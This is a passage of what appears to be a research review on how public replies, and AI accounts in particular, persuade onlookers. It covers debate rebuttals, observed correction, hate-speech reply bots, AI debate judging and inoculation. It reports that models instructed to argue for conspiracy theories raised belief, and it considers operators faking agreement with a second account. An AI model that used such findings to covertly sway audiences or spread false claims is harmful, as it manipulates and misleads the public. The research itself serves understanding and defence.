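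Combining the two rebuttals had no detectable extra benefit. The confidence intervals are compatible with a modest one, but most of the evidence for it comes from the smaller experiments. In the largest, with 921 people, the estimates were −0.07 for attitude and −0.01 for intention. If a second rebuttal adds so little, a longer reply may not persuade onlookers more than a short one. That would differ from what Hackenburg and colleagues found among conversation partners, although these debates compared only a few scripted replies.

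Individual experiments gave less consistent results than the averages suggest. Topic rebuttal had no detectable effect in the second experiment, and technique rebuttal had none in the third. In the climate experiment, the denier did not measurably reduce people's intention to act, and neither rebuttal changed it. These experiments had 148 to 201 participants each, so they could easily have missed small effects. In the largest experiment, both kinds of rebuttal protected attitudes and intentions.

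The replies helped most among the groups that the denier had harmed most. In the American experiments, each kind of rebuttal on its own helped by about 14 or 15 points out of 100 among more conservative participants, compared with about 5 to 7 among more liberal ones. This is some evidence against the fear that correcting people publicly will make a resistant audience hold its views more firmly. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis as a main test, and they found no such political difference in their German samples.

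Schmid and Betsch also contacted the participants in their third experiment again after a week to measure whether the effects lasted, but some of those who dropped out differed sharply from those who stayed. The table shows how much their intention to get vaccinated had changed immediately after the discussion, in points out of 100.

| Version | People who later dropped out | People who returned |
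|---|---|---|
| No reply | −25.3 | −12.2 |
| Both rebuttals | −0.9 | −5.7 |

The rebuttals had initially made a difference of 6.5 points (12.2 − 5.7) among the people who later returned and 24.4 points (25.3 − 0.9) among those who dropped out. Analysing only the people who returned would have understated the reply's benefit, so the researchers decided not to analyse the follow-up. The lasting effect of such replies remains unknown, and any study that follows onlookers over time could have the same problem.

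### More speakers, or a warning

If onlookers follow what most people seem to think, adding speakers to one side should help that side. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three laboratory experiments with 887 students in Germany. The students watched a mock television discussion about the same invented vaccine. Some saw three advocates for science facing three deniers, and others saw five advocates facing one denier.

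Outnumbering the denier did not protect the audience in any of the three experiments. In the first two, only one person on each side spoke, so the other guests merely showed which side was larger. In the third, everyone spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among more people. Results from the first experiment, with 101 students, suggested that a majority might help if an advocate also answered the denier, but results from the second, with 390 students, showed no sign of this.

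In the second and third experiments, at least 80% of the students correctly recalled how many advocates there were, so they had not simply overlooked the majority. The majority may have been too small to persuade them, or they may have discounted it because all the advocates worked for the same agency. Schmid and colleagues doubt both explanations, since another study found that smaller majorities and sources that relied on one another could still persuade people.

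Likes also differ from a panel of invited experts because they seem to show what ordinary readers think, rather than whom a producer chose. The experiments therefore don't rule out an effect of likes, but they do suggest that an operator would gain little by dividing the arguments one AI account could have made among five.

A warning before the discussion worked better. Some students first read a short text about false balance, the practice of giving two sides equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. The text warned them that they might encounter false balance but didn't identify the coming discussion as an example. Such warnings are also one part of inoculation.

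In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage to students' attitudes, their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. In the third, it again protected intention and confidence, but its effect on attitudes was too small to distinguish from chance. The warning helped whether or not an advocate answered the denier, though an advocate's answer had a larger effect on every measure in both experiments.

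Some of the warning's apparent benefit may have come from students doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which they could probably guess from a text about misleading debates. The students were also well educated, and the researchers caution that the same warning might help other audiences less.

### Why asking about other people doesn't work

Researchers could avoid much of this trouble by showing people a message and asking how far it would sway others, but the answers would be unreliable. People tend to think that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983.

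Suppose 100 people read the AI account's replies about bus lanes. On average, they guess that the replies would move other readers by 10 points and say that they themselves moved by 2. If an experiment with a control group finds an effect of 5 points, their guess about others is double that and their report about themselves is less than half of it. Averaging the two answers wouldn't help, because nobody would know the size of each error without running the experiment.

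Similarly, ratings of persuasiveness can fail to detect a reply that works. In the first experiment by Schmid and Betsch, exposing the denier's technique reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated, but it had no detectable effect on how persuasive they rated either speaker. Schmid and Betsch found the same mismatch in their second experiment, where people rated the strength of each speaker's arguments.

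In both experiments, people who rated the denier's case more highly also moved further towards the denier's position. In the climate experiment, exposing the technique improved ratings of the advocate's arguments and protected attitudes. Ratings may therefore help to explain why some people move more than others, but they are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after.

### Watching someone else get corrected

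Observed correction occurs when people see someone else's false claim corrected in public, as when Grok answers a request to check a post on X. It seems to be common. Bode and Vraga (2021), in *Value for Correction*, analysed a survey of Americans who regularly used social media, carried out in late March 2020. About 57% had seen someone share misinformation about COVID-19 in the past week, and 51% of those had also seen someone being told that what they had shared was misinformation. The share of all respondents who had seen both was therefore

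0.57 × 0.51 ≈ 0.29

Nearly three in ten regular users saw a correction in a single week. That week fell at the start of a pandemic, so the usual figure may be lower. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as misinformation, so some of the claims they had in mind may have been true.

About 69% of respondents agreed that people should respond when they see misinformation, although 47% also thought that responding just confuses everyone. These are opinions about corrections, and only an experiment can show whether corrections change what onlookers believe.

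Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode have run several such experiments using simulated feeds. In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (2017), they varied the number and source of corrections to a false claim about the Zika virus. One reply from an ordinary user did not reduce false beliefs, but one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did. In a 2018 experiment, also about Zika, ordinary users' corrections reduced false beliefs only if they cited a source.

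In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed 610 people recruited online an imitation Twitter feed of six posts. One was a meme claiming that pasteurising milk destroys its nutrients. One group saw the meme with no replies, while the other three saw two users reply that the claim was false, one linking to the CDC and the other to the Food and Drug Administration.

The three sets of replies gave the same facts in different tones. One was neutral, one sympathised with the person who posted the meme, and one called that person an idiot. All three left onlookers with fewer false beliefs than the meme alone did, with no detectable difference between their effects. The insults did make the original post seem ruder, though its wording was the same for everyone.

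The lack of a difference applies to fairly mild insults about milk. Participants rated the rude replies only about 4 out of 7 for incivility on average, and the researchers say tone may matter more on emotional or partisan subjects. The third experiment by Schmid and Betsch hints at this. They changed the ending of the technique rebuttal so that the advocate called the denier's claims untenable, and participants then judged the advocate's character more harshly than in the other versions. That rebuttal had no detectable effect on attitudes or intentions. Schmid and Betsch suspected the new wording was the reason, though they had not tested it separately.

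The milk experiment also shows that a reply can persuade onlookers of something the original post never mentioned. The meme was about nutrition, but one of the replies added that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria. Onlookers who saw that reply were less likely to believe that raw milk is safe. The AI account in the bus-lane thread could therefore persuade onlookers who don't share the resident's worry about deliveries if it added a point about cost or safety.

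The replies were also just one or two sentences long, so people who read only a line or two of a thread may still pick up a simple factual correction. Their opinion of a policy such as bus lanes is probably harder to change, because it depends on priorities as well as facts.

These experiments controlled what people saw, which limits how well their results apply to real feeds. Participants in the milk experiment had to stay on the page for at least 15 seconds and could not click the links. The posts came from strangers, whereas real feeds often include friends and familiar accounts. The debate experiments used an invented vaccine, which avoided frightening people away from a real one but also meant that no participants had long-held opinions about it.

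In the debate experiments, the researchers also excluded 429 of the 2,202 people who finished, or about 19%, for reasons such as failing a question about the discussion or finishing too quickly. Including those people did not change the overall pattern of results, but the results cover only people who went through the whole discussion.

### The original message and the reply

To measure how an AI account's replies affect onlookers, evaluators need to separate the effect of a reply from that of the post it answers. The human experiments measured different parts of an exchange.

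| Experiment | What differed between groups | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Walster and Festinger; Brock and Becker | Whether listeners seemed to be overhearing | How persuasive the original message was |
| Axsom, Yates and Chaiken | How an audience responded | How persuasive the original message was |
| Schmid and Betsch, before and after | Nothing; each person's answers were compared over time | The whole discussion, mainly the denier's message |
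| Schmid and Betsch, between versions | Whether and how an advocate answered | The reply |
| Schmid and colleagues | The number of speakers, a warning, and whether an advocate answered | The majority, the warning and the reply, each separately |
| *Do the right thing* | Whether two users corrected the meme, and in what tone | The replies |

Evidence about the original message is most useful for AI accounts that start discussions. For accounts that reply to other people, the best human evidence comes from the debate and correction experiments, which compared the same claim with and without a reply. The published comparisons in both sets left out people who saw no claim, so they can't show whether the replies fully undid the claim's effect on onlookers.

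This gap matters more in a real thread, because more people read a post than read the replies beneath it. Suppose the resident's post moves its readers 0.4 standard deviations against the bus lanes, and the AI account's reply moves anyone who reads it 0.3 back. In an experiment where everyone reads both, the average change is

−0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1

Now suppose that half of the nine hundred people who see the thread read the post, and that only a fifth of the nine hundred go on to read the reply. The average change becomes

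(0.5 × −0.4) + (0.2 × 0.3) = −0.14

The reply undoes three-quarters of the post's effect in the experiment but less than a third in the thread. If the resident's post were accurate and the AI's reply misleading, the harm the reply could do would be limited in the same way. But an AI account that wrote the first post would have the larger audience.

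## Experiments on people who watch an AI argue

In a few experiments, an AI argued and the person measured was either not its main target or watched another party give in. These experiments cover hate speech, healthy eating, factual disputes and conspiracy theories, and each reproduces only part of an onlooker's situation.

### A bot that answers hateful posts

The experiment most like a public thread studied people who usually stay silent online. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Civilbot, a chatbot that replies to hateful posts, and tested how 52 people reacted to it. Through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, they recruited people who often used online communities and took an interest in subjects such as gender and race, and who did not endorse hateful posts but rarely challenged them. Participants were 18 to 27 years old, and nearly all had at least started university.

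Each participant picked eight questions from a list of 27 on an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They read a few neutral answers under each question, then a hateful one about a group such as nurses or Koreans. After they filled in a short survey, Civilbot's reply appeared under a name that identified it as an official platform account. They could like the reply or write a comment before taking a second survey.

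GPT-5 had written the replies in advance, in styles that combined three choices:

- a question, or some other kind of sentence
- a friendly tone, or a sharp one
- an appeal to reason, such as facts that contradict the post, or an appeal to emotion, such as sympathy for the people it attacks

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 styles, and every participant saw each of them once, in random order.

Participants found Civilbot fairly credible (3.33 out of 5) and mostly agreed with it (3.31). But they rated the strength of its reasons at only 2.84, and in interviews many called its replies formulaic, shallow or irrelevant. Appeals to reason were rated higher than appeals to emotion, especially in a friendly tone. One participant dismissed Civilbot's declarations of solidarity as a machine typing words.

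Participants also rated, before and after each reply, how confident they felt about answering hateful posts and how willing they were to join in. Both ratings rose only slightly on average, and none of the three style choices made a detectable difference. The interviews suggest that the small average change hides reactions in opposite directions.

| Quality of Civilbot's reply | Why some people felt readier to respond | Why others felt less need or ability to respond |
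|---|---|---|
| Good | It gave them a starting point or an argument to build on | It had already made their case for them |
| Poor | They wanted to correct it or add what it had missed | If an AI couldn't answer the post, they doubted they could |

The interviews can't show how common each reaction was. But if good AI replies often keep people from posting their own, an AI account could change what later onlookers see. Suppose three people were about to defend the bus lanes, but stayed silent because the AI account had already done it. Later readers would see one comment in favour of the lanes instead of four, and might conclude that few people support them.

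Wang and colleagues did not measure whether Civilbot changed anyone's opinion of the groups under attack. Their participants already opposed hate speech, so most had little room to improve their opinions, although one recalled believing a post about Koreans and feeling angry until the reply offered another view. The study also had no group that saw the hateful posts without a reply, so answering the same questions twice could explain some of the small rise in confidence. The comparisons between styles are more reliable because each person saw a random pairing of styles and posts.

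Participants could hardly miss the replies, which appeared on their own after a survey. The researchers had removed all likes and other reactions, and a researcher was present during the sessions. One participant said the lack of privacy had kept them from commenting.

Another participant worried that the more closely a reply addressed the hateful author's motives, the less relevant it would be to everyone else. Similarly, an answer about deliveries may miss what other readers of the bus-lane thread care about.

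### When a second AI gives in

Onlookers often see how the person being addressed responds to an argument. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested whether people show conformity, the tendency to bring their opinions into line with those of others, when they see an AI change its position.

The researchers recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. In the control condition, participants talked only with an AI persuader that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In the other three conditions, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation, and the persuader tried to convince Yuu as well. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages for both AIs.

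Yuu began by raising doubts. In two conditions it gave in at the third of five exchanges, and in the other it held out to the end. In the condition where it held out and one of the two where it gave in, Yuu and the participant had first chatted about habits such as exercise or sleep to get to know each other.

Participants' attitudes to eating well, on a five-point scale, improved by 0.625 points more when a friendly Yuu gave in than when a friendly Yuu held out. They also improved by 0.358 points more with no Yuu at all than with the Yuu that held out. So the benefit of a friendly Yuu that gave in, compared with no Yuu, was

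0.625 − 0.358 ≈ 0.27 points

The same subtraction places every condition against the control.

| Yuu's behaviour | Attitude change compared with having no Yuu (points) | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | No |
| Gave in, with no chat beforehand | −0.16 | No |
| Held out, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | Yes |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that an AI that gives in can make persuasion more effective. Their data support this when the comparison is with an AI that refuses, but neither version of the yielding Yuu clearly beat a persuader working alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an AI that refuses weakens persuasion than that one that gives in strengthens it.

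Participants also reread the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each point. Acceptance jumped at the third exchange when Yuu gave in, but not when Yuu held out. However, Yuu's doubts had kept acceptance below the control condition's level in the first two exchanges, so part of the jump may have been a recovery. Before the conversation began, participants had also practised judging whether an AI had accepted persuasion, which probably drew their attention to Yuu's change of mind.

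These people were not really onlookers, because the persuader addressed them as well as Yuu and they wrote replies throughout. The topic was also eating well, which few people object to. If the result carries over to the bus-lane thread, the resident could protect onlookers by continuing to disagree. An operator who used a second account to fake a change of mind might gain less than expected, particularly if onlookers had no reason to like that account.

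In earlier experiments, people watched without taking part. Suzuki and Yamada (2004), in *Persuasion through overheard communication by life-like agents*, studied users of a shopping website who overheard two animated characters. Saito, in *"Overheard" Persuasive Communication Using Agents*, reports that the same pair's 2005 paper found that an overheard pitch made people more eager to buy than the alternative they tested. Sasaki and Inaba cite a 2019 experiment by Kaneko, Iwasaki and Nakanishi, in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent had a larger effect on how much people liked a topic than direct persuasion did. These results suggest that people can sometimes be easier to persuade when they are watching than when they are addressed directly, but the machines in these experiments predate today's chatbots.

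### Judges of AI debates

In research on AI debate, many more people have read arguments between machines. Two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. The aim is to let people supervise AI systems on questions they couldn't settle alone. A judge who only reads the transcript is in some ways like an onlooker, because both follow an argument without taking part in it.

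*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, while the AI debaters could see and quote the text. Judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help.

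The debaters in that test had information that the judges lacked. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, without privileged access to the answers. Across five conditions, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. They chose one of two statements and rated their confidence before and after the AI made its case. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

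| What judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single AI adviser, whom they could question | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the small fall with a single adviser was not. However, the debate group started ten points behind, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may have been a return towards that level. It finished 8.8 points ahead, which is about half the difference between the two groups' changes.

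Other judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is too close to guessing to show that the debate influenced their answers to the second question.

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An evaluator who used AI judges instead of human readers could get the direction of an effect wrong.

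### Accuracy can hide persuasion

Debate studies usually report how often judges are right, which can hide how much an AI swayed them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which argued for the correct answer about half the time, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

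The adviser nevertheless changed many people's answers. In 223 sessions, it argued against the answer the judge had first given. The published figures imply that judges switched to the adviser's side in about 133 of them:

133 ÷ 223 ≈ 60%

When the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer, judges switched only about 14% of the time. The adviser moved 71 judgments away from the right answer and 62 towards it, so accuracy barely changed. An evaluation of persuasion therefore has to record movement towards the side the AI defended, whether or not that side is correct.

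These judges could question the adviser, so the 60% comes from people who took part in the conversation. They could also question the debaters, so even this study's debate results reflect an onlooker's experience less closely than those of Carro and colleagues.

Some debate researchers measure changes of opinion. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), three people voted before and after each full debate between AI systems. When both systems argued reasonably well, the voters' own beliefs about the motion mattered more than debating strategy. If the same is true of onlookers, an evaluation that used only one or two issues could make the audience's existing opinions look like a difference between models.

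A judge must give a verdict at the end and may therefore read more critically than an onlooker, who can scroll past without forming an opinion.

Making judges choose a verdict can make small changes in belief look large. If a judge thinks a statement is 49% likely to be true before a debate and 51% likely afterwards, the verdict flips even though the judge's belief has moved by only two points. The same person reading a public thread might notice no change at all. Confidence ratings capture some of the detail that a verdict leaves out, and a 0 to 100 agreement scale with a control group would capture more.

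Finally, a formal debate gives two equally capable models the same amount of space. The bus-lane thread has an AI that can write 300 words in a second arguing with a resident typing on a phone, so its readers may see something closer to the one-sided case a single adviser makes. The difference could grow as models improve. Khan and colleagues found that making both debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, while making a single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. Nobody has shown that human onlookers respond the same way, but the result is a reason to test an AI's public arguments both with and without a capable opponent.

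### What people post afterwards

An AI can also reach onlookers through the person it persuades. If the resident chats privately with the AI and then posts in favour of the bus lanes, their followers read an argument that the AI influenced but didn't write.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured the first step of this indirect route. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory.

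AI was about equally good at raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered belief by about 11.

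The fourth experiment asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models rated each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The main measure combined the post's position with the chance that anyone would see it:

weighted sharing = (position − 50) × likelihood of sharing

A post rated 80 that its author was 40% likely to share would score (80 − 50) × 0.4 = 12. A fierce post that its author would never share would score zero.

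As a simpler measure, Costello and colleagues also counted the participants who were more likely than not to share a post for or against the theory. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people were willing to post, even when it changed their beliefs considerably.

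| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's came close. GPT-5.2 had the opposite effect because it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory moved people's posts about three times as far as arguing for it.

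A test of belief alone would not have shown this difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with possibly false claims that others will see. The difference may be smaller for a policy such as bus lanes, because supporting one is less likely to make someone look foolish than endorsing a conspiracy theory.

To see what the figures could mean for an audience, suppose 100 people have the conversation, everyone does as they said they would, and each post reaches 50 readers. An AI arguing against the theory would prevent about 24 posts in its favour, or

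24 × 50 = 1,200 views

It would also add about 1,100 views of posts against the theory (22 × 50). Claude arguing for the theory would add about 450 views of posts supporting it (9 × 50). It is unknown how many of those readers would change their minds, because only the people and models rating the posts read them.

The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Participants wrote the second post minutes after the conversation, when its arguments were fresh. No control group discussed an unrelated subject, so the changes in posting are only before-and-after differences, although the comparison between arguing for and against rests on random assignment.

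In the first experiment, a second conversation soon after the first rebutted the AI's false claims and lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Onlookers, however, may miss a correction, as when someone reads the resident's post but never sees the resident retract it.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web found no study in which some people talked with an AI and others watched the same exchange. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to have a conversation or read a static message, but the two groups saw different text. In the 2026 debate experiment, people with a single adviser could ask questions and people who read a debate could not, but the two groups also saw different arguments.

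If onlookers and the people talking with the AI see different exchanges, a difference in persuasion between the two groups could come from the arguments or from the experience of taking part. A yoked design would hold the arguments constant by having onlookers read exactly what a person and an AI wrote to each other.

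## Inoculation studies: preparing an audience before the argument arrives

Onlookers may differ in how prepared they are for the same exchange. Someone who already knows the flaw in a claim about journey times will react differently from someone seeing the claim for the first time. Inoculation is meant to prepare people by warning them of a coming attempt to persuade them and showing them a weakened version of the argument along with a refutation.

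The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s from an analogy with vaccines. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off a stronger one later. McGuire suggested that exposing people to a weak argument against their opinion could similarly help them resist stronger arguments later.

An inoculation message has two parts. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of the theory, calls them threat and refutational pre-emption. Threat means that people realise their opinion is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. A warning can bring this about. Refutational pre-emption presents an opposing argument and answers it, so people have a defence ready.

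Suppose a group that opposes the bus lanes expects the AI account to say that journeys are now 30% faster. The group could send neighbours a leaflet warning that accounts on X will soon try to win them over with impressive figures. The leaflet would then briefly state the 30% claim and explain that it compares a busy school morning with one in the summer holidays. Neighbours who later saw the claim in the thread would have an answer to it.

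The method can work even if the leaflet is wrong. If the 30% figure came from a fair comparison, the same two parts could still prepare people to reject a sound argument.

McGuire first tested the theory on health beliefs that hardly anyone disputes. *The underdeveloped population dimensions of inoculation theory in public health* (Compton, 2026) gives the example that annual medical exams are important. In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave some students arguments supporting such beliefs and gave others arguments against them, along with refutations. When the students later read an attack, those who had seen the refuted arguments held on to their beliefs more firmly.

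*Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, a study of vaccine misinformation, cites a later meta-analysis with the same pattern. Inoculation produced more resistance than supportive messages or no message, and it worked equally well against arguments it had not refuted. That matters for AI because nobody can predict every argument a model will write.

### Claims and techniques

The leaflet inoculates people against one claim. An AI account could drop that claim and write another in seconds, so many recent studies teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead. One technique is the false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones, as in "either we scrap the bus lanes or the high street dies". Someone who learns to spot it could also notice it in a post about schools or taxes.

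Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five short animated videos, each about one manipulation technique. In six randomised experiments, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a version that used the technique or a neutral version of the same message.

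In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. Their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones improved much less, by 0.10 to 0.32, and two of the five videos had no detectable effect on what people were willing to share. The recognition test comes close to measuring whether people remembered the lesson, so the smaller figures are a better guide to the videos' practical value.

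The researchers also ran two of the videos as skippable advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, some of the people who had watched for at least 30 seconds saw one question asking which technique, if any, a headline used. A control group with similar demographics got the question without the video. Across 22,632 answers, people who had watched a video did about 5% better. On a standardised scale for comparing percentages, the effect was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

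YouTube showed the videos to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds:

967,347 ÷ 5,400,000 ≈ 0.18

If the people who skipped learned nothing, the average gain across everyone who saw the advertisement begin was only about 0.9% (0.18 × 5%). The 5% may be too high, because people who chose to keep watching may have been more interested in the subject than the control group was.

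Every headline in the YouTube test used a manipulation technique, so viewers who had become suspicious of all headlines would also have scored better, just by choosing "none of these" less often.

People also spot a technique more easily when a question asks about it than when they are scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the skill carries over to a feed and found that inoculation helped only to a limited extent. Very short lessons may not be enough either. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 50-second videos helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, but 20-second versions mostly did not.

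### How fast protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that followed people for about a month, with 11,759 participants in total. One experiment used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Among people with no preparation, the petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who had first read an inoculation message, the average rose from 84.7% at the start to 92.1% at the end.

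Different groups saw the petition immediately after the inoculation message, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. Some of the 29-day group read the message again after about a week. Other experiments used *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread invented misinformation, or the YouTube video about emotional language. The table gives standardised effects compared with people who had no inoculation.

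| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days. The reminder seems to have restored some of it, but the difference between 0.28 and 0.48 was too small to rule out chance. The video's effect looks the most durable, but Maertens and colleagues say in their discussion that it lost significance within two weeks unless people got a reminder. One good result at 29 days is therefore weak evidence that videos protect people for a month.

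The video experiment compared three kinds of reminder. The one that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, without repeating the warning, had the largest effect after 29 days (0.44). A reminder that only repeated the threat did little better than no reminder (0.26 compared with 0.23). People's memory of the original lesson also predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt to resist. An audience that gets only a warning may therefore lose its protection sooner than one that also learns how to answer the argument.

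Testing people can also remind them of the inoculation, as Maertens and colleagues found when they compared their video experiments. Quizzing the same participants after a day, a week and a month could therefore make protection look longer-lasting than it would be for ordinary readers.

### Better judgement or general suspicion

People can reject more false posts because they have become better at telling true posts from false ones, an ability researchers call discrimination, or because they have started to doubt everything. Researchers call a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" response bias. The concern in inoculation studies is a bias towards "false", or general suspicion.

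Suppose someone judges 100 true posts and 100 false ones before a lesson. The table shows two ways the lesson could change their answers.

| | False posts they call false | True posts they call false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| After, with better discrimination | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| After, with more suspicion | 75 | 35 | 40 |

A test that used only false posts would score both outcomes as the same improvement, from 60 to 75. In the last row, however, the person also rejects as many additional true posts as false ones. The result is worse if most of what they read is true. In a feed with 90 true posts and 10 false ones, the extra suspicion would make them reject 1.5 more false posts and 13.5 more true ones.

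Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that playing *Bad News* or a similar game, *Go Viral!*, did not make people better at telling true news from false. They reanalysed five papers in which people rated true and false news before and after playing. Control participants had played Tetris or done nothing.

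They measured discrimination as roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item as more reliable than a random false one. Someone who lowers every rating by the same amount keeps the same score, so general suspicion, which they measured separately, doesn't count as an improvement.

| Standardised change from before to after | Inoculation game | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (may be chance) |
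| Suspicion | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The inoculation games made people more suspicious without clearly improving their ability to tell true items from false ones. One earlier study seemed to show an improvement, but its true items were obviously reliable and its false ones were ambiguous. People who become more suspicious lower their ratings of ambiguous items most, so the gap between their ratings of true and false items can widen even if they have learned nothing about telling the two apart.

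Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this a serious drawback because rejecting good evidence about vaccines may do more harm than believing a rumour about phone masts.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without increasing general suspicion. Another reply was to change the training. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that adding exercises with feedback to the games improved people's ability to tell real from misleading news.

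The larger analysis doesn't settle the dispute because, as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, all 33 experiments came from the supporters' own research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false posts that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them would not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent study that found people became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

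*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. "Prebunking" is a broad term for answering misinformation before people encounter it. The preprint found that inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to call information false but did not make them better at telling true from false, whereas paying them for correct answers did. The two analyses included different experiments and different kinds of training, which may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence that inoculation makes people reject false items is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't also make them reject true ones.

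### Passing the protection on

Inoculated people may tell others what they have learned, which researchers call post-inoculation talk. A neighbour who read the leaflet could explain the flaw in the 30% figure to a friend, or in a comment under the AI account's reply. The refutation would then reach onlookers who had never seen the leaflet.

*Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* summarises the main evidence. Ivanov and colleagues found that people who received an inoculation message talked about the topic more than a control group did, and that this talk was statistically linked to their greater resistance later. But the researchers did not randomly assign who talked, so people who were already more resistant may have had more to say.

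Compton notes that studies have largely been limited to counting inoculated people's conversations and measuring how those conversations affect the speakers' own opinions. It is still unknown whether inoculation protects people who never received it.

Second-hand protection could be weaker or even harmful. Researchers control the wording of an inoculation message, but not what a neighbour says about it. The neighbour might repeat the 30% claim and forget the explanation, so the friend would hear the claim without its refutation. Or the neighbour might say only that nobody should trust the account, which would teach the friend general suspicion.

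### Labels and warnings about AI

Platforms could more easily attach a label or a warning to an AI account than teach every reader to answer its arguments. People sometimes call such labels and warnings prebunking, but *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that they don't necessarily meet the core criteria of inoculation. An "AI-generated" label, for example, doesn't warn readers that anyone is trying to persuade them.

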